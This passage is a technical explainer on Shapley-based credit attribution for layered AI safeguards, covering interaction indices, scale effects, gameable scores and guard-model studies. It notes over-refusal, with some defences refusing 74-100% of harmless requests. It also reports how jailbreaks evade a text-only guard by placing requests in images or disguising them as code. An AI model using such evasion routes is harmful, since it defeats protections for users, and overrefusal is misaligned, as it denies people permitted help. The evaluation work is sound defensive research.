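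Versions of the additivity, symmetry and null player axioms do not determine the weights, so Grabisch and Roubens added the condition that the interaction of $i$ and $j$ must equal $i$'s Shapley value when $j$ is permanently on minus its Shapley value when $j$ is permanently off. A's credit is 0 if B is always on and 60 if B is always off, so the difference is again −60. A designer can read the index as the change in one safeguard's credit when the other becomes a fixed part of the system.

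The interaction index can distinguish portfolios whose measures have the same individual credits. In each of three earlier portfolios, A, B and C had credits of 30, 30 and 20. The index for A and B is −60 where they stop the same 60 attacks, 0 where each stops a different 30, and +60 where they stop 60 only when both are on.

Pair indices can also recover the losses that the credits don't show. If no effect involves more than two safeguards at once, a safeguard's credit plus half the sum of its pair indices equals its leave-one-out effect. For A, this gives the correct losses of 0, 30 and 60 in the three portfolios. Subtracting half the sum instead gives A's effect alone, which is 60, 30 and 0.

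### Harsanyi dividends

Whether an effect involves more than two safeguards depends on what is left over after the smaller groups have been counted. The *Harsanyi dividend* $m(S)$, which takes its name from the economist John Harsanyi, is the part of a coalition's value that none of its smaller subsets accounts for. If $v(\varnothing) = 0$, a single safeguard's dividend is its effect alone. A pair's dividend is the pair's value minus the dividends of its two members, and the dividend of a group of three is its value minus the dividends of the three members and the three pairs. In general,

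$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T), \qquad v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T).$$

In the running example, the dividends are 60 for A, 60 for B, 20 for C, −60 for the pair A and B, and zero for every other combination. The earlier proof that the Shapley value is unique used these same amounts.

As in that proof, the Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its group. With three safeguards, and with subscripts for the groups,

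$$\phi_A = m_A + \tfrac{1}{2}(m_{AB} + m_{AC}) + \tfrac{1}{3} m_{ABC}, \qquad I_{AB} = m_{AB} + \tfrac{1}{2} m_{ABC}.$$

The half in the second formula comes from averaging over two contexts. The interaction of A and B is $m_{AB}$ with C off and $m_{AB} + m_{ABC}$ with C on. The triple dividend, $m_{ABC}$, is thus the amount by which switching on the third safeguard changes the interaction of the other two. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that this amount is the same whichever safeguard counts as the third.

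The three-layer portfolio with independent failures has a nonzero triple dividend.

| Group | Dividend | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusals | 60 | |
| Input classifier | 70 | |
| Output filter | 50 | |
| Refusals and classifier | −42 | −31.5 |
| Refusals and output filter | −30 | −19.5 |
| Classifier and output filter | −35 | −24.5 |
| All three | 21 | |

In this example each layer stops the same share of attempts whatever else is on, so the positive 21 does not show that the three layers strengthen one another. It arises because each of the three layers could stop the same 21 per cent of attempts on its own. The single dividends count those attempts three times and the pair dividends subtract them three times, so the triple dividend adds them back once.

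The same arithmetic makes heavy redundancy look mild. Suppose again that a coalition stops exactly those attacks that at least one member would stop alone. Each attack that both $i$ and $j$ can stop then lowers their index by $1/(g-1)$, where $g$ is the number of safeguards in the portfolio that can stop it. A and B share 60 attacks that no other safeguard can stop, so their index is −60. If a third filter stops the same 60, every pair among the three has an index of −30, and with a fourth it is −20. A designer who looked only for the most negative entries would therefore notice a pair of duplicates before a group of four.

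### Different portfolios with identical credits and pair indices

Now consider a second invented portfolio beside the running example.

| Safeguards switched on | Running example | Second portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 60 | 55 |
| B | 60 | 55 |
| C | 20 | 15 |
| A and B | 60 | 65 |
| A and C | 80 | 85 |
| B and C | 80 | 85 |
| A, B and C | 80 | 80 |

A and B might be two tools that rewrite prompts to remove disguises, and C a classifier that reads the result. Rewriting a prompt once helps C recognise attacks, but rewriting it a second time garbles some prompts that C would otherwise have caught.

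The second portfolio's dividends are 55, 55 and 15 for the single safeguards, −45 for A and B, 15 for A and C, 15 for B and C, and −30 for all three. The credits and indices follow from the two formulas above:

- A and B each receive 55 + ½(−45 + 15) + ⅓(−30) = 55 − 15 − 10 = 30.
- C receives 15 + ½(15 + 15) + ⅓(−30) = 15 + 15 − 10 = 20.
- The index for A and B is −45 − 15 = −60.
- The index for A and C, and for B and C, is 15 − 15 = 0.

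The second portfolio has the same six numbers as the running example. But adding B to A and C changes nothing in the running example, while in the second portfolio it lowers the number of stopped attacks from 85 to 80. Adding half the pair indices to B's credit predicts that removing B would not change the number of stopped attacks, when in the second portfolio it would raise that number by five.

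The two portfolios differ in their triple dividend, which the credits and pair indices don't show separately. Three safeguards have seven coalition values besides $v(\varnothing)$, but the three credits and three pair indices supply only six numbers, so one quantity is left undetermined. If each safeguard's score on its own goes up by $x$ and each pair's score goes down by $x$, all the credits and pair indices stay the same while the triple dividend changes by $6x$. Setting $x = -5$ turns the running example into the second portfolio.

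Because scores must lie between 0 and 100, $x$ could be anything from −20 to 40. Removing B from the full portfolio could let 40 more attacks through or stop 20 more, and the designer's table would contain the same six numbers in both cases.

Knowing how the safeguards behave narrows this range. If switching on a safeguard can never reduce the number of stopped attacks, $x$ must be zero, and the six numbers fit only the running example. This assumption is reasonable for filters that only block requests, but less so for tools that alter prompts. It also does not always give a single answer. In the three-layer portfolio, removing the input classifier could still cause a loss of anywhere from 8 to 21.5 percentage points under this assumption. The true loss is 14 points.

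In larger portfolios, credits and pair indices leave many more coalition values undetermined. Seven safeguards have 28 such numbers (7 credits and 21 pair indices) but 127 nonempty coalitions. Ten safeguards have 55 numbers and 1,023 coalitions. How much this matters depends on the size of the higher-order dividends, and researchers have measured three-way effects among the components of AI agents.

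### A pair that helps in one setting and hurts in another

In the second portfolio, the interaction of A and C is +15 when B is off, because A and C together stop 85 attacks but their separate effects sum to only 70. When B is on, the interaction is 80 − 65 − 85 + 55 = −15. The two values average to zero, as they would for two safeguards that never affect each other. Fujimoto and colleagues warn against taking an index of zero to mean that there is no interaction.

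Researchers who study the internals of models are familiar with effects that reverse in this way. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris use the example of "exclusive or", a function whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Changing one input from 0 to 1 raises the output if the other input is 0 and lowers it if the other is 1. They also mention attention heads (parts of a language model that move information between words) that take over a task only when the heads that usually perform it do not.

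A designer can check for interactions with few measurements by removing several components together and comparing the effect with the sum of the effects of removing them one at a time. A mismatch proves that some interaction exists, but a match doesn't prove that there are none, because interactions may cancel.

In the second portfolio, the check detects an interaction that the index misses. Removing A and C together from the full system lets 25 more attacks through. Removing only A stops 5 more attacks, and removing only C lets 15 more through, so the separate losses sum to 10. The joint loss is 15 larger than that sum, so the interaction of A and C when B is present is −15. The same test starting from the empty system would also give a gap of 15, but would show the two safeguards helping each other.

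A designer who runs all three safeguards needs the interaction value with B on, which is −15, but the index gives that context only half the weight. In a portfolio of seven, the context with all five other safeguards on gets one sixth of the weight, and so does the context with none of them on. The 30 contexts in between share the remaining two thirds. After a full factorial test, a designer can report the lowest and highest values of $I_{ij}(T)$ alongside the average without further testing. A wide range means the pair's interaction depends on which other safeguards are running.

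### Several indices for the same table

The Shapley interaction index is one of several ways to summarise the same contextual differences. Another is the *Banzhaf interaction index*, which extends the Banzhaf value and gives every context equal weight. The two indices give the same pair terms for three safeguards, because each pair then has only two contexts, but they differ in larger portfolios. Medium-sized contexts are the most numerous in those portfolios, so the Banzhaf index gives very little weight to the empty and full ones.

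A designer cannot simply add either index's pair terms to the Shapley values. In the running example, those values already sum to 80, so adding the pair term of −60 would reduce the total to 20. Three other rules change the single terms, the pair terms or both so that all the terms sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

When limited to pairs, *n-Shapley values* keep the Shapley interaction index for each pair and subtract half of it from the Shapley value of each member. In the running example, A and B each rise from 30 to 60, C stays at 20, and the pair term of −60 brings the sum back to 80.

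*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) defines each single term as the safeguard's effect alone and puts everything else into the pair terms. Each pair term averages the interaction of $i$ and $j$ over random orders of the safeguards, with only the safeguards that come before both switched on. The Shapley interaction index can be described similarly, but with $i$ and $j$ first merged into one player. Fewer safeguards tend to come before both of two separate players than before a merged pair, so the Shapley-Taylor index gives more weight to contexts with few other safeguards on. With three safeguards, it gives weight 2/3 to the context where the third is off.

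*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) treats attribution as an approximation problem. Shapley values are the single terms whose sums best predict the coalition values, if the prediction must be exact for the empty and full coalitions and errors for the other coalitions have certain weights. Faith-Shap solves the same problem with pair terms included. For the second portfolio, it gives 60, 60 and 20 for the single safeguards and −60 for the pair A and B. These terms reproduce the running example, so the running example is the best pairwise approximation of the second portfolio. This approximation is off by five attacks for each of the six coalitions between the empty and the full one.

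Here are the terms that each rule produces for the second portfolio.

| Rule | A and B, each | C | Pair A, B | Pairs A, C and B, C, each | Sum of all six terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values and Shapley interaction index | 30 | 20 | −60 | 0 | 20 |
| n-Shapley values | 60 | 20 | −60 | 0 | 80 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 55 | 15 | −55 | 5 | 80 |
| Faith-Shap | 60 | 20 | −60 | 0 | 80 |
| Banzhaf values and Banzhaf interaction index | 32.5 | 22.5 | −60 | 0 | 27.5 |

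Shapley-Taylor does distinguish this portfolio from the running example, for which its terms are 60, 60, 20, −60, 0 and 0, but it fails to distinguish others from it. In one such portfolio, A, B and C stop 60, 60 and 20 attacks alone, A and B together stop 70, either of them with C stops 90, and all three stop 80. The Shapley-Taylor terms are the same as in the running example, but adding B to A and C means 10 fewer attacks are stopped. Any rule that reports six fixed combinations of the seven coalition values will give some different portfolios the same terms.

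The rules differ in how they spread the dividends of larger groups. The next table shows what fraction of a group's dividend each rule assigns to each pair and each single member.

| Rule | Each pair in a group of three | Each member of a group of three | Each pair in a group of four | Each member of a group of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values and Shapley interaction index | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
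| n-Shapley values | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/3 | −1/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/2 | −1/6 | 3/10 | −1/5 |
| Banzhaf values and Banzhaf interaction index | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The Shapley interaction index assigns the six pairs in a group of four a total of twice the group's dividend. For a group of ten, the total is five times the dividend. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that this amplifies interactions. Their own index assigns the pairs a total equal to the dividend, while n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap offset the excess with negative single terms.

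None of these treatments shows that an effect depends on three components together. Suppose three components stop 60 attacks when all three are on and nothing otherwise. Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values give each component −10 and each pair +30. Shapley-Taylor gives each component 0 and each pair +20. Someone reading either set of terms might expect two of the components to stop some attacks without the third, but they would stop none. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the highest-order terms also include the effects of all larger groups. Adding terms for groups of three fixes this but makes the list longer.

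Even the sign of an interaction can depend on the rule used to calculate it. Tsai and colleagues describe a task for 11 people in which one person alone produces nothing. A group of two or more produces 1 unit per member, minus 0.1 for each pair of members, since two people may fail to cooperate.

| Index | Interaction of any two people | Weight on the empty context |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | +0.1 | 18% |
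| Shapley interaction index | 0 | 10% |
| Faith-Shap | −0.091 | 4.5% |
| Banzhaf interaction index | −0.113 | 0.2% |

When at least two other people are working, the interaction is always −0.1. It is +1.9 when nobody else is working, because two people can do the task and one cannot, and −1.1 when exactly one other person is working. The four indices disagree because they weight these two unusual cases differently. For safeguards, the case with nobody else working corresponds to a model with every other protection off. An index that gives this case heavy weight can make two safeguards look complementary when they are redundant in almost every other configuration.

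Tsai and colleagues consider a value close to −0.1 the sensible answer here and criticise Shapley-Taylor for favouring the empty context. That judgement suits someone who wants a good summary of all the coalitions. A designer who wants to know what each safeguard does by itself may still prefer Shapley-Taylor, because its single terms give that effect.

The number of evaluations needed can also affect the choice of index when a portfolio is too large to test in full. Faith-Shap can be fitted by regression to a sample of coalitions. In tests on film reviews of 15 words, Tsai and colleagues needed about 890 evaluations to reach a set accuracy for its pair terms, compared with about 2,800 for Shapley-Taylor and 4,000 for the Shapley interaction index, which they estimated from random orders. The tree-based method of Thies and colleagues can compute up to ten different indices from one fitted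 model. Its error correction reliably improves the credits of single players but is less dependable for interactions. They recommend it mainly for games with fewer than 30 players, and found that it could worsen estimates for groups larger than pairs.

Readers can't tell which number a table contains from the word "interaction" alone, because there are so many rules for computing one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that attributions have meaning only relative to their assumptions, which studies should report. For a pair term, a report should name the index, the largest group size it includes and the contexts it averages over. It should also state the scale of $v$, because changing the scale can reverse the term's sign.

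In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) studied a model that controls a simulated robot arm using camera images, the arm's own position and a written instruction. Each player in their analysis is one type of input during one phase of the task, such as the wrist camera during the opening movements. A coalition's value is the robot's chance of success when uninformative inputs replace all the players outside the coalition.

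Kim and Park average $I_{ij}(T)$ over sampled contexts, with each context size equally represented. If contexts of the same size were also equally likely, this average would estimate the Shapley interaction index, because each context would have the weight given at the start. Kim and Park nevertheless say that their term is "not an approximation of the Shapley interaction index" and describe it as a context-averaged difference. A reader would need the exact sampling rule to know whether it measures the same thing as another study's Shapley interaction indices.

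The same study also tests whether a later input makes up for the loss of an earlier one. It does this by taking the pairwise difference in a single context, with all other inputs intact, and reversing its sign. Among pairs selected for their negative average interaction and then screened further, 81 per cent passed the test, compared with 19 per cent of control pairs. Kim and Park treat the result as evidence about that one context, not as a separate finding about interaction.

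Kim and Park also checked the strongest pairs on 32 new contexts each. The positive pairs averaged +0.182 and nearly always kept their sign, while the negative pairs averaged only −0.066 and kept theirs less consistently. They take this as a hint that redundancy depends on which other inputs are available, although noise in the estimates could produce the same pattern.

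## How much does the answer depend on what is scored and how a safeguard is removed?

Suppose two filters fail independently. The first lets 10 per cent of attacks through and the second 20 per cent, so together they let through 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent. A designer who scores the share of attacks stopped gets coalition values of 0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.98, and a pairwise interaction of 0.98 − 0.9 − 0.8 = −0.72. A designer who scores the logarithm of the share that still succeed gets an interaction of 0. The same test results therefore make the filters look like close substitutes on the first scale and unrelated on the second.

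The first number follows from independence alone. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of attacks that the two filters let through, the interaction in the share stopped is

$$(1-p_1p_2)-(1-p_1)-(1-p_2) = -(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

This *independence benchmark* is negative whenever both filters stop something, because whichever comes second has fewer attacks left to stop. Better filters make it more negative. Taking the logarithm turns the product $p_1p_2$ into a sum, so the benchmark is zero on a log scale.

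A designer who scores the share stopped should therefore compare a measured interaction with the benchmark rather than with zero. The measured value minus the benchmark equals $p_1p_2 - p_{12}$, where $p_{12}$ is the share of attacks that gets past both filters. In the running example, A and B each let 40 attacks in 100 through, so their benchmark is −0.6 × 0.6 = −0.36, or −36 attacks per 100. The measured interaction is −60, which is 24 lower, because 40 attacks get past both filters and independent filters would let only 16 past.

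A and C have an interaction of zero, but this does not make them independent. Independent filters of the same strength would have an interaction of −0.6 × 0.2, or −12 attacks, and would let 32 attacks past. A and C let only 20 past because they never stop the same attack. If the score counts reductions in risk as gains, their interaction on the logarithmic scale is +0.20, while that of A and B is −0.40.

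If the model resists some attacks without any safeguards, the independence benchmark should use each filter's pass rate among only the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If half of all attacks succeed against the bare model, and the two filters separately cut this to 20 and 10 per cent, they let through 0.4 and 0.2 of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Independence then predicts that 50 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of all attacks succeed with both filters on.

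### Credits calculated from a formula

With independent safeguards, every coalition's value follows from the individual rates. Wei and Wei (2025), in *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors*, study this case as part of a class called product games. Writing $q_i = 1 - p_i$ for the share that safeguard $i$ stops alone, its Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = q_i \int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - q_j t)\, dt.$$

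The integral also averages over orders, by giving each safeguard a random arrival time between 0 and 1. If $i$ arrives at time $t$, each other safeguard is already on with probability $t$, so an attack gets past safeguard $j$ with probability $1 - q_j t$. The product is the probability that the attack gets past every other safeguard and remains for $i$ to stop. For the input classifier in the earlier three-layer portfolio, the formula gives 0.7 × (1 − 0.55 + 0.1) = 0.385, which matches the 38.5 points calculated from the coalition values.

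Wei and Wei apply the formula to a network whose web server, database server and sensor have independent probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of being compromised. The probability that at least one is compromised is 0.722, and their shares of it are 0.384, 0.231 and 0.106. If a new vulnerability raises the database server's probability to 1/2, the sensor's share falls to 0.097, although the sensor itself hasn't changed. Similarly, improving one of several independent filters lowers the credit of the others when the score is the fraction stopped. On the logarithmic scale, each independent filter's credit is $-\log p_i$, whatever else is in the portfolio.

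The formula also removes the need to list coalitions. In a test with 100 players, Wei and Wei calculated all the credits to within rounding error in 29,800 arithmetic operations. A faster version, which calculates one credit exactly and derives the rest from it, took about 17,600 operations and had errors below 0.0000004. Sampling 100,000 random orders took 40 million operations and had errors of up to 0.0008.

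A designer who tests each safeguard alone and calculates the scores for combinations by formula has assumed that the safeguards fail independently. The resulting credits cannot show that two filters miss the same attacks, because the filters were never tested together. Such correlated failures are one of the main things a designer would want to discover.

Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, also used a formula for coalition values. They tested a customer-support agent against four types of disruption: corrupted application data, misleading messages, altered tool results, and system faults such as timeouts. For each type, they estimated the average drop in the agent's chance of completing a task. They set the value of any combination to the sum of its members' drops, capped at 1. They reported shares of 46 per cent for system faults, 38 for altered tool results, 12 for corrupted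 data and 4 for messages.

When the four drops add up to less than 1, the formula contains no interactions between the types of disruption, and each type's Shapley value is its own average drop. Above that total, the only interaction comes from the cap. Agarwal and colleagues state that the Shapley values capture interactions between the types, but the percentages are not evidence about what happens when two disruptions occur together. They may still be a fair summary of the four separate effects.

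### A change of scale that reverses the ranking

The choice of scale can change which safeguard ranks first, even when the designer has measured every coalition. Here is another invented portfolio of three safeguards.

| Safeguards switched on | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| A | 40% |
| B | 50% |
| C | 60% |
| A and B | 20% |
| A and C | 10% |
| B and C | 2% |
| A, B and C | 1% |

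The next table gives the Shapley values under three scores. The third score is the expected number of attempts an attacker needs to succeed once, assuming each attempt succeeds independently at the rate shown. It equals one divided by the success rate, so the full portfolio raises it from 1 to 100.

| Score | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of attacks stopped | 33.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 99 |
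| Reduction in the base-10 logarithm of risk | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 2 |
| Increase in expected attempts | 19.1 | 38.8 | 41.1 | 99 |

A gets the most credit in percentage points and the least on the other two scales. When A is added first, it stops 60 attacks in 100, more than B or C would. When it is added last, it cuts the success rate by only one percentage point, from 2 to 1 per cent, but that halves the risk and doubles the expected number of attempts needed for a success. Adding C last cuts the rate from 20 to 1 per cent, a factor of twenty. The logarithmic and expected-attempts scales give these late reductions much more weight than percentage points do.

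The sign of an interaction can also depend on the scale. In percentage points, the interaction of B and C is +8 with A off and −11 with A on, giving an index of −1.5. On the logarithmic scale, it is +1.18 with A off and +0.70 with A on, giving an index of +0.94. The −11 is negative even though B and C do better together than independent filters of the same individual strengths would. With A on, they let 1 per cent of attacks through, while the independent filters would let 5 per cent through.

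The right scale depends on what the designer is trying to reduce. If each successful attack does about the same harm and the number of attempts is fixed, percentage points measure the harm avoided. If an attacker keeps trying until one attempt works, the expected number of attempts may be a better measure. A logarithmic scale gives every halving of risk equal value, whether from 100 to 50 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent.

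The logarithm is undefined when no attack succeeds. A designer can add a small number to avoid this, but that choice also affects the credits. Small errors in measured risk also change the logarithm more when the risk is near zero. If a judge wrongly marks one extra answer in 100 as harmful, a measured risk of 40 per cent rises to 41 per cent and its logarithm barely changes, but a measured risk of 1 per cent doubles and its logarithm rises by 0.30.

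The two simpler measures, leave-one-out effect and effect alone, each give the same ranking on both scales. The leave-one-out effects of A, B and C are 1, 9 and 19 percentage points, or 0.30, 1.00 and 1.30 on the logarithmic scale, so C comes first on both. Every leave-one-out effect starts from the same full portfolio, so the ranking depends only on the order of the reduced portfolios' scores, which no increasing change of scale can alter. The ranking by effect alone is also unaffected, with A first on every scale. The Shapley value adds up differences taken at many points along the scale, so stretching one part of the scale can change the ranking.

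### Refusals, attack mix and judges

A filter that blocks everything stops every attack, so designers often subtract a penalty from the score for refusing harmless requests. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared defences on several commercial models in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. On Google's Gemini models, the configuration with the best safety figures refused between 74 and 100 per cent of the harmless requests used for comparison.

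The size of the penalty for false refusals can change how the safeguards rank. In the running example, A, B and C have credits of 30, 30 and 20. Suppose that, of 100 harmless requests, A wrongly blocks ten, B two others and C another two. If one false refusal cancels one stopped attack, additivity gives credits of 20, 28 and 18. If it cancels one and a half, the credits are 15, 27 and 17, and A falls from second place to last. The same method can include other kinds of usefulness, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks, but each needs a weight relative to stopped attacks.

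Changing the mix of attacks has a similar effect. If the designer increases the number of attacks that only C stops from 20 to 40, the credits for A, B and C become 30, 30 and 40. C moves from last place to first, although the safeguards haven't changed. The right mix is the one the deployed system will face, which the designer usually has to guess.

Two reasonable scores can produce very different rankings. Zhou and colleagues ranked their ten types of jailbreak attack by how often each succeeded against an undefended Llama-3-8B model, and again by how much safer the model became when examples of that type alone went into a defensive prompt. The rank correlation was only 0.215, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Role-play attacks never succeeded against the undefended model but were the second most useful for defence. Attacks that add an optimised string of characters succeeded most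 often but ranked seventh for defence.

A human or a language model also has to judge whether each answer is harmful, and judges disagree. Zhang and colleagues scored answers with GPT-5-mini and then repeated the scoring with three models from other providers. The absolute success rates depended on the judge, but every comparison they report kept its direction and statistical significance. This is more reassuring for comparisons in percentage points than for a score based on logarithms, where the absolute success rate affects how much each reduction counts.

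### Can someone choose the score to favour a player?

Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, argue that choices like these leave so much freedom that the resulting credits are partly arbitrary. A *semivalue* is any average of marginal contributions whose weights depend only on coalition size, such as a Shapley value, a Banzhaf value or a leave-one-out effect. They study credit for individual items of training data, where a coalition's value is the performance of a model trained only on the items in that coalition.

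They group scores into *ambiguity sets*, whose members are equally defensible for the task. One set contains rescaled versions of the same score, such as mean squared error and its square root, which always rank models the same way but produce different Shapley values. Another varies how heavily the score penalizes false alarms relative to other errors, as in the penalty example above. A third varies how to score coalitions too small to train a sensible model. An analyst might train a simpler model on them or give them the same value as no data, and one widely used software package ignores coalitions with fewer than five items by default.

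Diehl and Wilson call a valuation *gameable* if someone can find the score in such a set that most favours a chosen group, using little more computation than it takes to calculate the credits normally. If the set is a short list, they can calculate the credits under each score and pick the best. Diehl and Wilson prove that fast methods also exist for some much larger sets, including the continuous range of false-alarm costs.

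The study tested three classification tasks and two regression tasks. In one test, the analyst could choose any cutoff up to 10 per cent of the dataset and give every coalition below that size the value of an untrained model. In a credit dataset, moving from the least to the most favourable cutoff raised the median item's payout by about five times the average payout, and some items gained up to fifteen times the average. Other tests compared two error measures in the regression tasks and varied the weight on false alarms from 1 to 1.5 in the classification tasks. These choices also shifted the ranks of typical items substantially. A filter that removes the lowest-ranked tenth of items would keep between 2 and 5 per cent of all items under one score but remove them under another.

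Banzhaf values were much more stable than Shapley values when the treatment of small coalitions changed, because they give those coalitions little weight. Under the other two changes, they were about as unstable as Shapley values. Leave-one-out effects don't use small coalitions at all. Diehl and Wilson point out that the ranking of these effects stays the same under any increasing rescaling of the score, but it can still change when the analyst alters the relative weight of different errors.

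The sizes of these shifts may not carry over to safeguards. A single training example usually changes a model's accuracy very little, so a small change in the score can be large compared with the example's credit. A portfolio has fewer members than a training set, and each has a much larger effect. But the ranking still reverses in the three-safeguard portfolio above, so a vendor selling A would prefer percentage points and a vendor selling C would prefer logarithms.

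Gaming is particularly easy in a full factorial test if the designer keeps every answer, because they can then recalculate the credits under a new scale, penalty or attack mix without further runs. An honest designer can use the same records to check whether a conclusion holds under several reasonable scores. Diehl and Wilson also suggest that the affected parties could agree on the score, or that a regulator could limit the choices.

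### Removing, replacing or simulating

A value function also has to specify what happens to the players outside the coalition. An input filter can simply be switched off, but a guard model might be removed, replaced by a weaker model or left running with different instructions. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in teams of language-model agents. It defines an attribution by three choices: how the researcher changes an agent, how the average weights the coalitions, and which behaviour of the whole system is scored.

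They compared four ways of changing an agent. The right-hand column gives a similar change to a safeguard.

| Intervention | What Lu and colleagues did | Similar change to a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Took the agent out and ran the system again | Switching off a guard model |
| Simulated removal | Asked a language model to predict the result without the agent | Estimating from logs what would have got through |
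| Model replacement | Gave the agent a different underlying model but kept its role and tools | Swapping in a cheaper guard model |
| Prompt optimisation | Rewrote the agent's instructions to improve performance | Rewriting the guard's policy |

The main tests used teams of four or five agents running on GPT-5.4. The teams crafted items in a Minecraft-like game (the PlanCraft benchmark), did office work (WorkBench), did research in a collection of documents, and solved competitive programming problems. The agents worked independently, exchanged messages as equals, reported to an orchestrator that assigned the work, or did both of the last two. The researchers estimated credits on 100 tasks and ran each configuration three times.

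Testing all coalitions on PlanCraft cost an average of $264 with real removal and under $7 with simulated removal. The next table shows how well two of the simulating models predicted the real PlanCraft scores. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and a negative R² means guessing the average score for every coalition would have been more accurate. A rank correlation of 1 means the predictions put the coalitions in the right order.

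| Team structure | GPT-5-mini, R² | GPT-5-mini, rank correlation | GPT-5.4, R² | GPT-5.4, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.38 | 0.47 | −17.90 | 0.18 |
| Equals exchanging messages | 0.78 | 0.72 | −10.21 | 0.56 |
| Orchestrator | −15.61 | 0.74 | −39.48 | 0.67 |
| Orchestrator and messages | −2.16 | −0.08 | −7.79 | −0.06 |

The simulations mispredicted 30 to 52 per cent of individual PlanCraft cases, mostly by predicting success where the reduced team failed. GPT-5.4 overestimated success more than the smaller model did. Asking the judge to follow a detailed rubric, revise its answer or vote over several attempts did not consistently help. When the researchers repeated the real removals, the rank correlations between runs were 0.76 to 0.86, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement between simulated and real removals.

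Simulation worked best on the programming tasks, where the answer was obvious because only one agent, the Coder, could write to the solution, so every team without it scored zero. For independent agents on these tasks, the predictions had R² values of 0.79 to 0.96. In the document-research tasks, independent teams all scored poorly, and the predictions ranked the coalitions nearly backwards, with correlations from −0.72 to −0.77. Shapley values calculated from such predictions still add up exactly, but to the predicted total rather than the real one.

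Which agents appeared important also depended on the intervention. In every team with an orchestrator, removing it did more harm than removing any other agent, with Shapley values from −0.16 to −0.34 on a success scale from 0 to 1. Replacing its model with GPT-OSS-120B changed success by only −0.04 to +0.03, so the teams needed an orchestrator but not that particular model in the role. Removing the Coder had Shapley values of −0.62 and −0.64 in teams without an orchestrator, while improving its prompt gained only 0.02 to 0.03.

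These differences affected the results when Lu and colleagues used the credits to choose one agent whose prompt they would rewrite. Choosing by the Shapley values for removal gave an average success rate of 44.2 per cent across the benchmarks. Choosing by the effect of the rewritten prompts gave 48.0 per cent with leave-one-out and 49.1 per cent with Shapley values. A designer who plans to replace a guard model should likewise measure the effect of a replacement, since the damage from switching the guard off doesn't show what a replacement would change.

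### When leave-one-out comes close to Shapley

The choice of coalition weights mattered less in this study. Shapley, Owen and Myerson values produced similar rankings, and leave-one-out rankings had average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 with the Shapley rankings, depending on the intervention. Leave-one-out reduced the number of tokens, the units of text that language model providers charge for, by a factor of 2.2 to 11.9. Acting on its rankings gave nearly the same task success, though choosing which safeguards to keep raises further problems.

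Part of this agreement came from agents the system could not work without. If every coalition without the Coder scores zero, both methods will rank the Coder first. When the researchers kept the essential agent in every coalition and compared only the others, the correlation fell by an average of 0.113. In WorkBench, where two agents had identical roles and tools and could substitute for each other, the correlation was much lower, between 0.10 and 0.50.

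Safeguard portfolios are more likely to resemble WorkBench, because designers add overlapping filters on purpose. In the running example, one ranking is the exact reverse of the other.

### Accuracy and ethics in a medical system

Lu and colleagues also examined MDTeamGPT, a system in which language-model agents act as doctors and reviewers discussing a patient. They replaced each agent's GPT-5-mini model with Qwen 3.5 and measured the leave-one-out effect on two scores, accuracy on 100 medical exam questions and performance on 200 medical ethics questions.

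The agents ranked in nearly opposite orders on the two scores. Replacing the Specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, more than replacing any other agent's model did. Replacing the Safety Reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 0.01 and ethics by 0.08. A change of 0.01 in accuracy is one exam question, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

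The researchers then replaced the models of the three agents that seemed to hurt ethics while adding little to accuracy: the agent that assigns patients to doctors, a reviewer that records the doctors' reasoning, and the Specialist. The ethics score rose by 4 percentage points and accuracy stayed the same. When they instead removed three agents, chosen by how their removal affected the ethics score, that score fell by 4.6 points and accuracy fell slightly. A single importance score for each agent would have hidden both the conflict between the two goals and the difference between replacing an agent and removing it.

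### What the guard is allowed to read

Even a filter that is either on or off can receive very different credit depending on what it can read during the test. Zhang and colleagues studied systems in which a guard checks each request before the main model answers. If the guard blocks the request, the user receives a fixed refusal message and the request never reaches the main model. Otherwise, the main model may still refuse because of its own safety training. Counting the fixed messages therefore separates the guard's refusals from the model's without any new tests.

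They tested a text-only guard called WildGuard in front of two open-weight models that accept both text and images. In each test they sent 100 harmful requests. The guard's share of all refusals depended almost entirely on what it could read:

- When the attacker put the request in an image, the guard blocked nothing and its share was 0 per cent.
- When the attacker disguised the request as a programming task or as formal logic, and the guard read that disguised text, its share was 41 to 45 per cent.
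- When the evaluator gave the guard the plain request behind the disguise, it blocked 98 requests in 100 and its share was 99 per cent.

The last arrangement cannot occur in a deployed system, because an attacker who disguises a request does not also send the original. Testing a guard on the original therefore makes its task easier than it will be in use.

Text-only guards failed on images because they never received them, so they gave the same verdict whatever an image contained. In a test with a third model, WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests when they were sent as text but none when they were sent as images. It also blocked none of 200 harmless image requests. A guard that could read images blocked 99 of the 100 harmful requests in both forms.

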